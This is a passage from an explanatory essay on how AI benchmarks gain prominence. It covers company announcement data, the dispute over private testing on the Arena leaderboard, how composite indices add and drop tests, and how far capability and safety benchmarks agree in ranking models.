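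| MMLU-Pro | 47 | 83% | 14 |
| AIME 2024 | 33 | 79% | 52 |
| AIME 2025 | 61 | 89% | 34 |
| AIME 2026 | 6 | 94% | 4 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 12 | 96% | 9 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 27 | 88% | 51 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 5 | 91% | 10 |

More than twice as many models had scores on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU, and the MMLU-Pro scores were further apart. Because MMLU-Pro had advantages over MMLU, its success doesn't show that the name helped. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) compares five base models whose scores span about 12 points on MMLU and 25 on MMLU-Pro. Mellum 2, a small model released in 2026, ranked fourth on MMLU and first on MMLU-Pro, so the shared name doesn't guarantee a similar ranking.

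AIME 2026 left the best models much less room to improve. The six with reported scores averaged about 94%, and most of their scores differed by little more than one problem. Developers had adopted a new test that was already nearly saturated. New problems can reduce the risk that a model has already seen the answers, but they don't make the test harder.

The 2025 contests provide a better but still rough test of whether a familiar name helps a benchmark. AIME and HMMT both set new problems that February, but 61 models had scores on AIME and only 12 on HMMT. Recognition may explain part of the difference, since AIME 2024 was already a common benchmark, but AIME answers are also easier to mark automatically because they are whole numbers. For the 2026 contests, the counts were nearly equal, at six models for AIME and five for HMMT, though they cover only the first few months after the contests.

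In Price's model, a familiar name could have a lasting effect by acting like a larger starting value *a*. If the name made *a* five times as large, the benchmark's expected number of uses would remain five times that of an unknown test released at the same time, even as both grew.

This advantage differs from the lock-in that comes from published scores. Nobody can directly compare a score on MMLU-Pro with one on MMLU, so the successor can't build on the results already published for the original. Any head start must come from something else, such as recognition, trust or convenience. This is closer to the argument from attention than to the argument from comparability. But a familiar name can also be informative, because developers already know how the format works and what its weaknesses are.

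A benchmark can inherit attention from an earlier one without sharing its name. Dan Hendrycks, a senior author of HLE, was also the first author of MMLU, and Phan and colleagues say they aimed to keep MMLU's broad coverage of subjects. More models in Zhu and colleagues' data had scores on HLE than on MMLU-Pro. HLE's difficulty, its organisers' reputation and its striking name could all have helped, but these counts cannot show how much each contributed.

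Inherited prominence doesn't last indefinitely. SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, replaced GLUE in 2019, but neither is among the 158 benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues kept for analysis. Newer benchmark families have also overtaken the leading tests of 2021. SWE-bench had scores for 57 models and the sixth version of LiveCodeBench for 56, while GSM8K had scores for only ten. Saturation therefore seems to give unrelated newcomers a chance to overtake established benchmarks, even though successors start with an advantage in recognition.

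Difficulty helps a new benchmark, but it isn't enough to make it prominent. ZeroBench, a test of reasoning about images, had the most headroom of any benchmark in the data, with an average score of about 14%, but only six models had scores on it. Difficulty also doesn't make a test valid. Each new AIME set still includes the easy arithmetic that Bean and colleagues criticised, and a faithful translation of MMLU still contains the errors that MMLU-Redux was meant to remove.

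## How AI companies and leaderboard operators choose benchmarks

Thousands of authors decide which papers to cite, and few gain much from any one choice. Much of the public attention to benchmarks comes from a far smaller group of AI companies and leaderboard operators. A benchmark becomes widely known when a large AI company reports a score on it when announcing a model, or when a popular leaderboard includes it. These companies and operators also have a stake in the results, since a high score helps sell a model and a well-known leaderboard brings its operator business.

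Baack and colleagues argue that company announcements have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main place where developers establish what their AI models can do. If so, models of cumulative advantage may fit benchmarks less well than they fit papers, because in those models prominence builds up from many small choices. A company that releases a dozen AI models a year can give a benchmark a dozen prominent mentions with a single decision.

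### The benchmarks in company announcements

Baack and colleagues found 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They counted a benchmark only if the announcement named it and gave a score in a main table or figure.

AIME 2025 appeared most often, in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. The paper's percentages fit a total of 94 announcements rather than 139, so this figure probably excludes releases that highlighted no benchmark. If so, AIME 2025 appeared in 44 announcements. The tenth most frequent benchmark appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Of all the benchmarks, 89 appeared in only one release, and 146 (63.2%) appeared in releases from only one developer.

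Some developers release far more models than others, so a simple count of mentions would favour the tests they prefer. Baack and colleagues therefore ranked benchmarks by the geometric mean of two counts:

$$\text{popularity} = \sqrt{N_{\text{developers}} \times N_{\text{releases}}}$$

A benchmark scores 4 if one developer features it in 16 releases or if four developers feature it in one release each. The score favors benchmarks that many developers feature, but one developer with many releases can still raise a benchmark's rank by featuring it repeatedly.

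The ranking depends heavily on which developers it covers. The table gives the ranks of six well-known benchmarks. MMMU is a set of college-level questions that involve images. Closed models are available only through their developers' services, while developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for others to run.

| Benchmark | All | Western developers | Chinese developers | Closed models | Open-weight models |
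|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 4 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| MMMU | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| MMLU | 10 | 14 | 8 | 35 | 6 |

AIME 2025 ranks first overall but not in any of the four groups. Some of the differences may have simple causes. For example, a developer whose model can't process images has no use for MMMU.

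Developers also disagree about what the same benchmark measures. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed LiveCodeBench under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". LiveCodeBench's programming problems could be good evidence of coding ability but poor evidence of general reasoning.

GPQA Diamond has moved even further from its original purpose. Its creators wanted difficult questions for research on how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they can't easily check. Although chemistry and physics make up 90% of the questions, Baack and colleagues place it among the leading tests of general knowledge and reasoning, along with MMLU-Pro and HLE. Almost three-quarters of the announcements featured at least one of the five most popular tests in this group.

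None of the 231 benchmarks tested for social bias or resistance to prompt injection. Developers usually put such results in separate technical documents that fewer people read. Desai and colleagues, for instance, list results on the social-bias benchmark BBQ for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Several companies can therefore regularly use a safety benchmark that has no prominence by Baack and colleagues' measure.

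### Benchmarks that companies make or fund

In 36 cases, a developer reported its model's score on a benchmark that it had wholly or partly created. More than half of these benchmarks came out in 2025. Companies may create tests because they have the money to pay experts and because older tests become too easy for their models first. OpenAI's work on SWE-bench Verified shows that a company can improve a flawed benchmark. But a company that designs a test chooses which abilities the test measures, and it can pick those in which its own models are strong.

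Funding can create a similar conflict of interest. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for its creation, and the two organisations agreed to keep the partnership quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024, with a FrontierMath score as one of the highlights. OpenAI promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the promise, but readers of the announcement didn't know about the conflict of interest.

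### Imitation and strategic choice

The steep fall from AIME 2025 to the many benchmarks with a single mention is what reinforcement would produce. It might seem that the benchmarks with one mention must reflect strategic choices instead, but reinforcement produces plenty of those too. In a simple model by the economist Herbert Simon, each new mention introduces a new benchmark with probability α, and otherwise repeats an old one in proportion to its past mentions. In the long run, the share of benchmarks with exactly one mention is

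$$p_1 = \frac{1}{2-\alpha}$$

This share is always at least half, compared with 38.5% in the announcements. The comparison is rough because many of the benchmarks predate 2025.

The benchmarks that one developer used repeatedly are better evidence of strategy. Of the 146 benchmarks that only one developer featured, 89 appeared in a single release and 57 in at least two. If developers mainly copied their rivals, some of these 57 should have spread. A developer may keep such a test because its models do well on it, or to compare a new model with its previous one. The second motive is a form of lock-in within a single company. Some of the 57 may have recurred only because a company released several sizes of a model together with the same table of scores.

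Company-made tests and shifting labels are also better explained by strategic choice than by imitation. The differences between groups of developers are too, although imitation could also explain them if developers copy only their closest rivals. During 2025, announcements featured fewer tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and more tests of AI agents. All 12 benchmarks for strategic planning came out that year. Developers were evidently willing to replace established tests with new ones that matched what they were selling.

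One year of data can't show whether cumulative advantage made the leading benchmarks popular. Several of them, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU, were already well known in January 2025, so the data don't cover the period in which they became popular. The 139 releases also come from only 11 developers, and a developer's choice of benchmarks for one model is hardly independent of its choice for the next. The announcements also don't show which tests a developer ran but didn't report.

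The data include dates, so someone could check whether benchmarks with more mentions in the first half of the year gained more mentions in the second half. A positive result would still be ambiguous, as in Price's urn game, because a benchmark's lasting appeal could produce the same pattern without any copying.

Companies' choices affect what researchers pay attention to. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for faulty test items. To decide which well-known benchmarks to audit, the researchers took the tables from five recent release reports, including those for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and kept the benchmarks cited in at least two of the reports. A company's mention of a benchmark can therefore lead people with no interest in promoting it to check it for faults.

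### How Arena ranks models

Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, has no fixed questions or answer key. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players who haven't all met. If models *i* and *j* have scores *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ, the predicted chance that *i* wins is

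$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_j - s_i)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead only about 52%. The method assumes that the results are an unbiased sample of each model's performance. It also assumes that if model A tends to beat model B and B tends to beat model C, then A tends to beat C.

Attention to Arena, which makes it a prominent leaderboard, is different from attention to the models it ranks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) credits Arena's rise largely to its usefulness, since multiple-choice tests failed to reflect how people use chatbots. The paper criticizes how Arena treats the models. If the criticism is right, the ranking is less valid, but that doesn't show that Arena became prominent for bad reasons.

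### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues studied about two million Arena votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model on Arena under false names and published a score for only one. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, or 43 counting those on Arena's image leaderboard. Google tested ten between January and March that year. The researchers found no private models from university laboratories.

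Choosing the best of several versions raises the score partly through luck, as repeated tuning on a fixed test does. The gain is larger when the versions' scores vary more. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, because more versions should bring a larger gain. If scores follow a normal distribution, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

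In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operator raised this weakness, objecting that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that even this gain disappears as new votes come in.

The two sides seem to have measured different things. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. The operator's 11 points is close to what luck alone would produce. Versions of a real model also differ in how much voters like them, and new votes don't remove that difference.

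Singh and colleagues tested both cases on the real site. Two identical copies of a small model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can publish the higher score benefits from the noise, at least until more votes arrive. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is about twice its standard error, so it is more likely to reflect a real difference.

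Whether picking the voters' favourite version counts as gaming depends on what the score is supposed to measure. The operator, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models match the preferences of millions of people. That is a fair defence if the score only measures which replies Arena's visitors prefer. It is weaker if readers take the score as a measure of general ability, or if the version on the leaderboard isn't the one people can use. Arena said, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was a special version tuned for human preference.

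### Unequal access to votes and data

Every vote also produces data that a company can use to improve its models. According to Singh and colleagues, 62.8% of this data went to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic through the contests their models took part in, while leading universities and non-profit laboratories together received less than 1%. On some days, a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

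The operator objected that open models had 40.9% of the votes, not the 8.8% it said the researchers had reported. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for models whose developers share everything needed to rebuild them, and 29.7% for those whose developers share only the trained model. The total, 38.6%, is close to the operator's figure.

To estimate how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained versions of a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its results on other tests improved little. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses a language model as the judge, so a model might not gain as much with human voters. Still, the experiment shows that a model can become much better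 at Arena-style requests without improving much elsewhere.

LMArena acknowledged that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. A model's past success therefore brings it more exposure, a form of cumulative advantage. The extra contests make the model's score more precise and give its developer more data, but they don't raise the score directly, because it depends on how often the model wins and against whom.

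Both sides had interests at stake. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on Arena. The operator depended on large companies to supply the models that visitors came to try. In its reply, the operator said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, more than it had tested for OpenAI or xAI.

### Arena's rules after the dispute

The operator said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but it promised to state explicitly that every company could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier wording had left this unclear. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's policy as of October 2026, adopts only some of the critics' recommendations.

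| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Arena shares scores of unreleased versions only with their developer |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, subject to Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose contests to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for the ranking's integrity and visitors' experience |
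| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

If some of a model's votes came in before its release, Arena also marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena had originally promised this only for companies that tested more than ten models at once. The rule addresses scores that are high by luck, but a company can still choose the version that voters like best.

The rules on sampling have become less specific. A policy from April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, said that new and leading models might appear more often, but the October version leaves this out. Both versions say that Arena reweights votes so that unequal exposure doesn't bias the scores.

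Some later changes concern validity more directly. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from contests that start in the middle of an ordinary chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added corrections for both biases. The new votes also involved longer, harder requests and more coding, so the ranking now measures preferences over a somewhat different set of tasks.

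In September Arena changed its measure of how well AI agents respond to correction, after noticing that the score didn't match the ability it was supposed to represent. The old version gave credit for fixing a mistake after a user complained, but none for getting the task right the first time, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit.

### How composite indices add and drop benchmarks

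Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for the November 2026 version, with knowledge work, coding, science and general abilities each weighted at a quarter. Because the company runs the tests itself, it doesn't need developers to publish scores and can replace a benchmark whenever it wants.

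The index's operator has often removed benchmarks. It added AIME 2025 in August 2025 and dropped it in January 2026, together with MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench. VentureBeat noted that AI companies had long cited all three in their marketing. The operator dropped GPQA Diamond in September 2026. These were the four most popular benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' data for 2025, so their popularity did little to keep them in the index. In October, the operator replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

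If an index confers prominence, developers should have mentioned these benchmarks less after the index dropped them. Simply comparing mentions before and after removal wouldn't settle this, because the index drops tests that developers would probably abandon anyway. Artificial Analysis (2026) called GPQA Diamond "exceptional" when it removed the benchmark, and gave saturation as the reason.

The four principles that Artificial Analysis sets out for its tests require it to test every model under the same conditions, interpret answers fairly, give instructions without worked examples, and disclose its methods. These principles cover how the company runs a benchmark but not the benchmark's validity, so a test of the wrong ability could satisfy all four.

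The company's reasons for particular changes are more relevant to validity. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted two newer sets of agent tasks because they were more realistic and could "better separate frontier models". Realism matters for validity because a test that resembles real work is more likely to predict performance at work. The company also checks its automatic graders against human judgement, which helps to show that they mark answers correctly. Evidence that index scores predict how well models do in actual jobs would support the index's validity more strongly than any of these.

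The September update also gave more weight to private tests, so that developers couldn't tune their models to the questions. This should reduce contamination, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors like those FutureHouse found in HLE. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) simulates a market of developers, evaluators, customers and investors. Keeping test questions and their weighting private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened the gap on a few. The simulation assumes a mismatch between what benchmarks reward and what customers need, and the paper presents its results as hypotheses to test.

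The index also includes tests made by companies. AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis created itself, carries 15% of the weight. Another 15% goes to FrontierCode 2.0, a private test from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. An obscure test added to the index can immediately affect the ranking of every leading model, without first collecting citations or users as it would have to under preferential attachment.

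Epoch AI instead links scores from many benchmarks statistically to place models on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) concentrates on highly cited models and leaves out versions tuned heavily for one benchmark, since their scores would misrepresent their general ability. Leaving out those versions protects validity, but the focus on citations selects models that have received attention. Just over half of the models in the data meet Epoch AI's definition of "notable". A model can qualify in several ways, including having more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, or a record score on a recognised benchmark.

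The last of these routes connects the two kinds of attention, because a record on a famous test can make a model notable when the same result on an obscure test would not. The method also requires models with scores on several benchmarks, which is another reason to leave out model versions built for a single test. A benchmark that few models have been tested on can therefore add little to the scale, however valid it is.

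## Whether different benchmarks rank models alike

Companies and leaderboard operators may promote benchmarks for poor reasons, and attention may decide which ones become prominent. This would do little harm if most benchmarks ranked AI models in the same order, because anyone comparing two models could then use whichever test was famous.

Different benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.73 put about 77% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

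Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that correlations are higher when the scores cover many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose general ability accounts for 90% of the variance in scores on each of two benchmarks, and unrelated factors account for the rest, so the benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9. If the variance in ability is only a ninth as large among current models, and the other factors vary as much as before, the correlation among those models falls to 0.5. Most people choose between current models, so the correlation among those models matters more to them.

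### Agreement among capability and safety benchmarks

Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks agree more when they are meant to measure the same thing. They labelled each of 56 benchmarks by what its creators said it measured. Seventeen were capability benchmarks, with labels such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 were safety benchmarks, with labels such as bias and refusal. The team ran 53 models from 31 families on up to 1,000 items per benchmark.

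The team dropped four benchmarks on which the best model scored hardly better than the median one, and four more because the rankings seemed to depend on whether models followed the answer format. On one of these four, the instructions asked for a single word, although 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two. The team then calculated the rank correlation between the model rankings for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

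Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed better than safety benchmarks with the same label, by an average of 0.29. Except for summarization, capability benchmarks with different labels agreed as well as those with the same label. A knowledge test therefore predicts the ranking on a reasoning test about as well as another reasoning test does. This supports the objection, since it matters little which of these tests is famous. It also casts doubt on their validity, because tests named after different abilities should rank models more differently.

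The choice of benchmark matters more for safety. Pairs labelled bias, refusal or safety detection (recognising unsafe material) often had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are badly built, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that vary independently. Two sound tests could therefore disagree. But if one of them becomes the standard test of bias, readers will learn little from its ranking about the kinds of bias it leaves out.

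Rankings use only total scores, so the team also examined individual answers on the 37 benchmarks that mark each item right or wrong. They used a standard formula from psychological testing, in which model *m* answers item *i* correctly with probability

$$P(Y_{mi}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, the team fitted the formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They hid 20% of the answers and compared how well the two versions predicted them, using AUC, the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. If using separate abilities raises AUC by close to zero, one ability describes both benchmarks well.

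| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Capability, same label | 0.012 |
| Ethics and capability | 0.012 |
| Safety, same label | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Over-refusal tests check whether models turn down harmless requests. Their rankings had an average correlation of −0.42 with those of refusal tests, since a cautious model does well on refusal tests and badly on over-refusal tests.

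The item-level results broadly match the rankings, although the formula assumes that each benchmark measures a single ability, which may not be true of many safety tests. The main pattern also held when the team split the models by release date. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones.

### What BBQ accuracy measures

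BBQ, the social bias test with the question about Maria and John at the gym, is an example of what can go wrong when a safety benchmark becomes standard. Its accuracy ranking of models was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. The gap of 0.15 is unlikely to be due to chance, since Desai and colleagues give an uncertainty range of 0.07 to 0.23. It also appeared among both older models (0.12) and newer ones (0.18).

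The gym question suggests why. Suppose two models answer 100 questions like it, where the correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. Model A gets 30 wrong, picking the stereotyped person 15 times and the other person 15 times. Model B gets only ten wrong, but picks the stereotyped person all ten times. Model B is 90% accurate and model A only 70%, but only model B's errors consistently follow the stereotype. Better reasoning can therefore raise BBQ accuracy without making a model less biased.

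BBQ has a separate bias score, but companies report accuracy more often. Desai and colleagues checked the releases of 11 recent commercial models and found results on bias for only three, two of which relied on BBQ accuracy alone.

The correlations may only show that BBQ tracks general ability, rather than reasoning in particular, because models rank so similarly on reasoning and knowledge tests. The case against BBQ accuracy is stronger because it also rests on the content of the questions.

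DecodingTrust-Fair, a second bias test, has models use details such as education, race and gender to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then compares the predictions across groups. A model that knows more about existing inequality may predict larger gaps and so get a worse fairness score. This may be why the test had more in common with knowledge tests than with other bias tests, by 0.14.

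### One scale for many benchmarks

If general ability explains most scores, a single scale should be able to replace a collection of benchmarks. Epoch AI's scale, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise with capability. The paper puts GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and GPT-4o's at 1.77. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, they would score about 88% and 33%.

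This formula gives the more capable model a higher expected score on every benchmark, so the method assumes that all benchmarks rank models in the same order. Its fit to real scores shows how good that assumption is. The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation.

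The exceptions fit a pattern of specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this second dimension "Claudiness". Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field.

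The researchers also compared capability with "time horizon", a separate measure based on how long people take on tasks that a model can complete. The combined scale predicted time horizons with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. The median for 18 individual benchmarks was 0.62. For SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, R² was negative, meaning they did worse than predicting the average for every model. These comparisons rest on few models, but they suggest that relying on one famous benchmark, such as SWE-bench Verified, can make predictions less accurate even when benchmarks mostly agree.

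### Rankings that survive unreliable scores

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts familiar complaints about benchmarks, including that researchers may overfit to them and that results transfer poorly to the real world. But he argues that model rankings can be reliable even when scores aren't. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy collection from the web that resembles ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

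Faulty answers can also distort scores without changing how models rank. Epoch AI gives an error rate of 43% for the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath. If no model gets credit on a faulty problem, a perfect solver scores 57%, and a model that scores 40% has solved about 70% of the sound problems. The published scores would then be much too low, but correcting them means dividing each one by 0.57, which leaves the order unchanged.

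Hardt doesn't extend this defence to the collections of tasks that people now use to compare language models. He notes that adding weak models to the comparison can change which strong model comes first. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with an average place of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weak models then join. They finish last on the first two tasks, but on the third they finish between B and A, which pushes A down to fourth. A's average place becomes 2 and B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

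Rankings of language models also differ between benchmarks because developers prepare their models for different tests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training every model on the same data for each benchmark. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order.

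With the extra training, the average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of pairs of models ranked in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. Before the training, the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed less with each other (0.55) than mathematics tests did with tests of common sense (0.64), but afterwards the agreement between GSM8K and MathQA was 0.84. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) also brought the GSM8K and MathQA rankings closer together, using a method that needs no training data from the benchmark.

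Unequal preparation therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement between benchmarks, at least among models of up to 14 billion parameters, the largest that Zhang and colleagues tested. But companies and leaderboards normally report scores without correcting for it. If developers prepare most for famous benchmarks, and some prepare more than others, the rankings on those benchmarks could be worse guides to performance elsewhere as a result.

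### How the choice of tasks changes the winner

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021), an older study, found much less stability at the top of rankings when it recalculated the results of established collections of tasks using only some of the tasks. SuperGLUE, for example, ranks models by their average score on eight language tasks. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and six of about 55 models came first in at least one of these versions. The order of the top three differed across nearly 60 of the 70 versions.

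Model rankings on Long Range Arena, a test of models that process long inputs, were similarly unstable. The overall winner didn't come first on any of the five tasks that the team examined separately. Leaving out one task changed the winner in two of the four cases they listed. Across 19 vision tasks, Kendall's τ between the ranking on a single task and the overall ranking averaged about 0.60, and it was negative for some tasks.

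Benchmarks can correlate highly despite these results, because a correlation over many models depends little on which one ranks first. If two benchmarks rank 45 of 50 models identically but reverse the top five, their rank correlation is still 0.998. Counting different winners can also exaggerate the disagreement, because a swap between two nearly equal models counts as much as any other change. Such a swap still matters to researchers who need to claim the best result, though a buyer may not care about it.

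The models in the study are now old, but *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) still cites this line of work as evidence that modestly changing a set of tasks can alter which model ranks first when researchers compare many models.

### Why agreement does not establish validity

Two benchmarks may agree because both depend on general ability, even if neither measures what its name says. If general ability is the only thing they share, their correlation is

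$$r_{12} = \lambda_1\lambda_2$$

where each λ is one benchmark's correlation with general ability. Two benchmarks with a λ of 0.85 have a correlation of 0.72 with each other. One could be a sound test of mathematical reasoning and the other a test of how many digits of pi a model can recite. Reciting pi would then be a fair guide to which model reasons better, but only while the two abilities improve together. A developer who trained a model to recite pi would break the link.

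Researchers disagree about how many separate abilities benchmark scores reflect. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts an analysis that found three factors in language models' scores with one that found a single general factor. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one factor accounted for 86% of the variation after every model was given the same preparation. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons between concepts don't remove the effect of general ability.

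Benchmarks may also agree because they share a format. Desai and colleagues compared bias tests that give separate results for race and gender. The average correlation between a race result and a gender result from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than that between two gender results from different benchmarks. The reverse would be expected if the tests measured distinct kinds of bias. A benchmark's design evidently affected how it ranked models far more than whether it tested for race or gender bias.

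They found a similar effect among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Sharing a format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as sharing a label did. When they divided formats only into tests graded by a language model and all others, format had a large effect and the label had no positive effect.

The apparent effect of format may partly be a difference between testing refusal and testing capability, because all but one of the refusal tests used a language model as the grader, while none of the reasoning or comprehension tests did. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, resembled other multiple-choice tests more than other refusal tests, but a single case is weak evidence.

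### Which research survives

Famous benchmarks can influence which models researchers build, as well as how they choose between existing ones. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. They checked papers that proposed improvements to pretrained language models and had more than 500 citations, and all of them used GLUE. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve relating two or more pieces of text, which suits the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. They suggest that other, equally reasonable tasks might have encouraged different designs, though nobody can test this directly.

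*Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader argument based on exaptation, a biologist's term for a trait that evolves for one use and later serves another. For instance, bones in the jaws of early mammals later became part of the middle ear. Research ideas can also find unexpected uses, but only if someone keeps working on them while they look uncompetitive. The paper argues that benchmarks make this harder, because a new approach has to compete with methods that have been tuned for years. It calls the resulting loss an "exaptation tax".

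Their examples include neural networks, which lost attention around 2000 to support vector machines, another machine learning method that looked stronger on the benchmarks of the time. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI, once researchers had more data and faster processors. But support vector machines may have worked better on the hardware available in 2000, as the benchmarks suggested. A benchmark also helped bring neural networks back in 2012, when a neural network won decisively on ImageNet.

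Lotfi and colleagues concede that they can't point to an innovation that benchmarks prevented, since all their examples eventually succeeded. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. The comparison gives a reason to support varied research, but it doesn't show how much innovation has been lost. They also accept that computing costs and the structure of the industry may have narrowed research.

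This loss has to be weighed against the progress that shared tests made possible. Lotfi and colleagues describe how, before the late 1980s, AI had no common standard for settling disputes between rival approaches. Funders such as DARPA, the American defence research agency, then promoted shared datasets and automatic scoring, which let laboratories compare results directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe benchmarks as the field's main way of coordinating research around shared problems. This benefit doesn't depend on which benchmark researchers share, so it can't justify the prominence of a particular one.

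The choice of benchmark may matter most in safety research, because people have to agree on what counts as safe or fair behaviour, whereas whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is judging. Lotfi and colleagues warn that without such agreement, benchmarks speed up progress toward "whichever operationalization happens to gain traction first". This is a real risk because safety tests with the same label correlate only weakly, so if a different test had become popular first, it could have rewarded quite different models. Lotfi and colleagues want several ways of judging research to exist side by side, so that work can be recognised even if it doesn't improve benchmark scores, but they aren't asking researchers to stop measuring safety.

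### What an arbitrary winner costs

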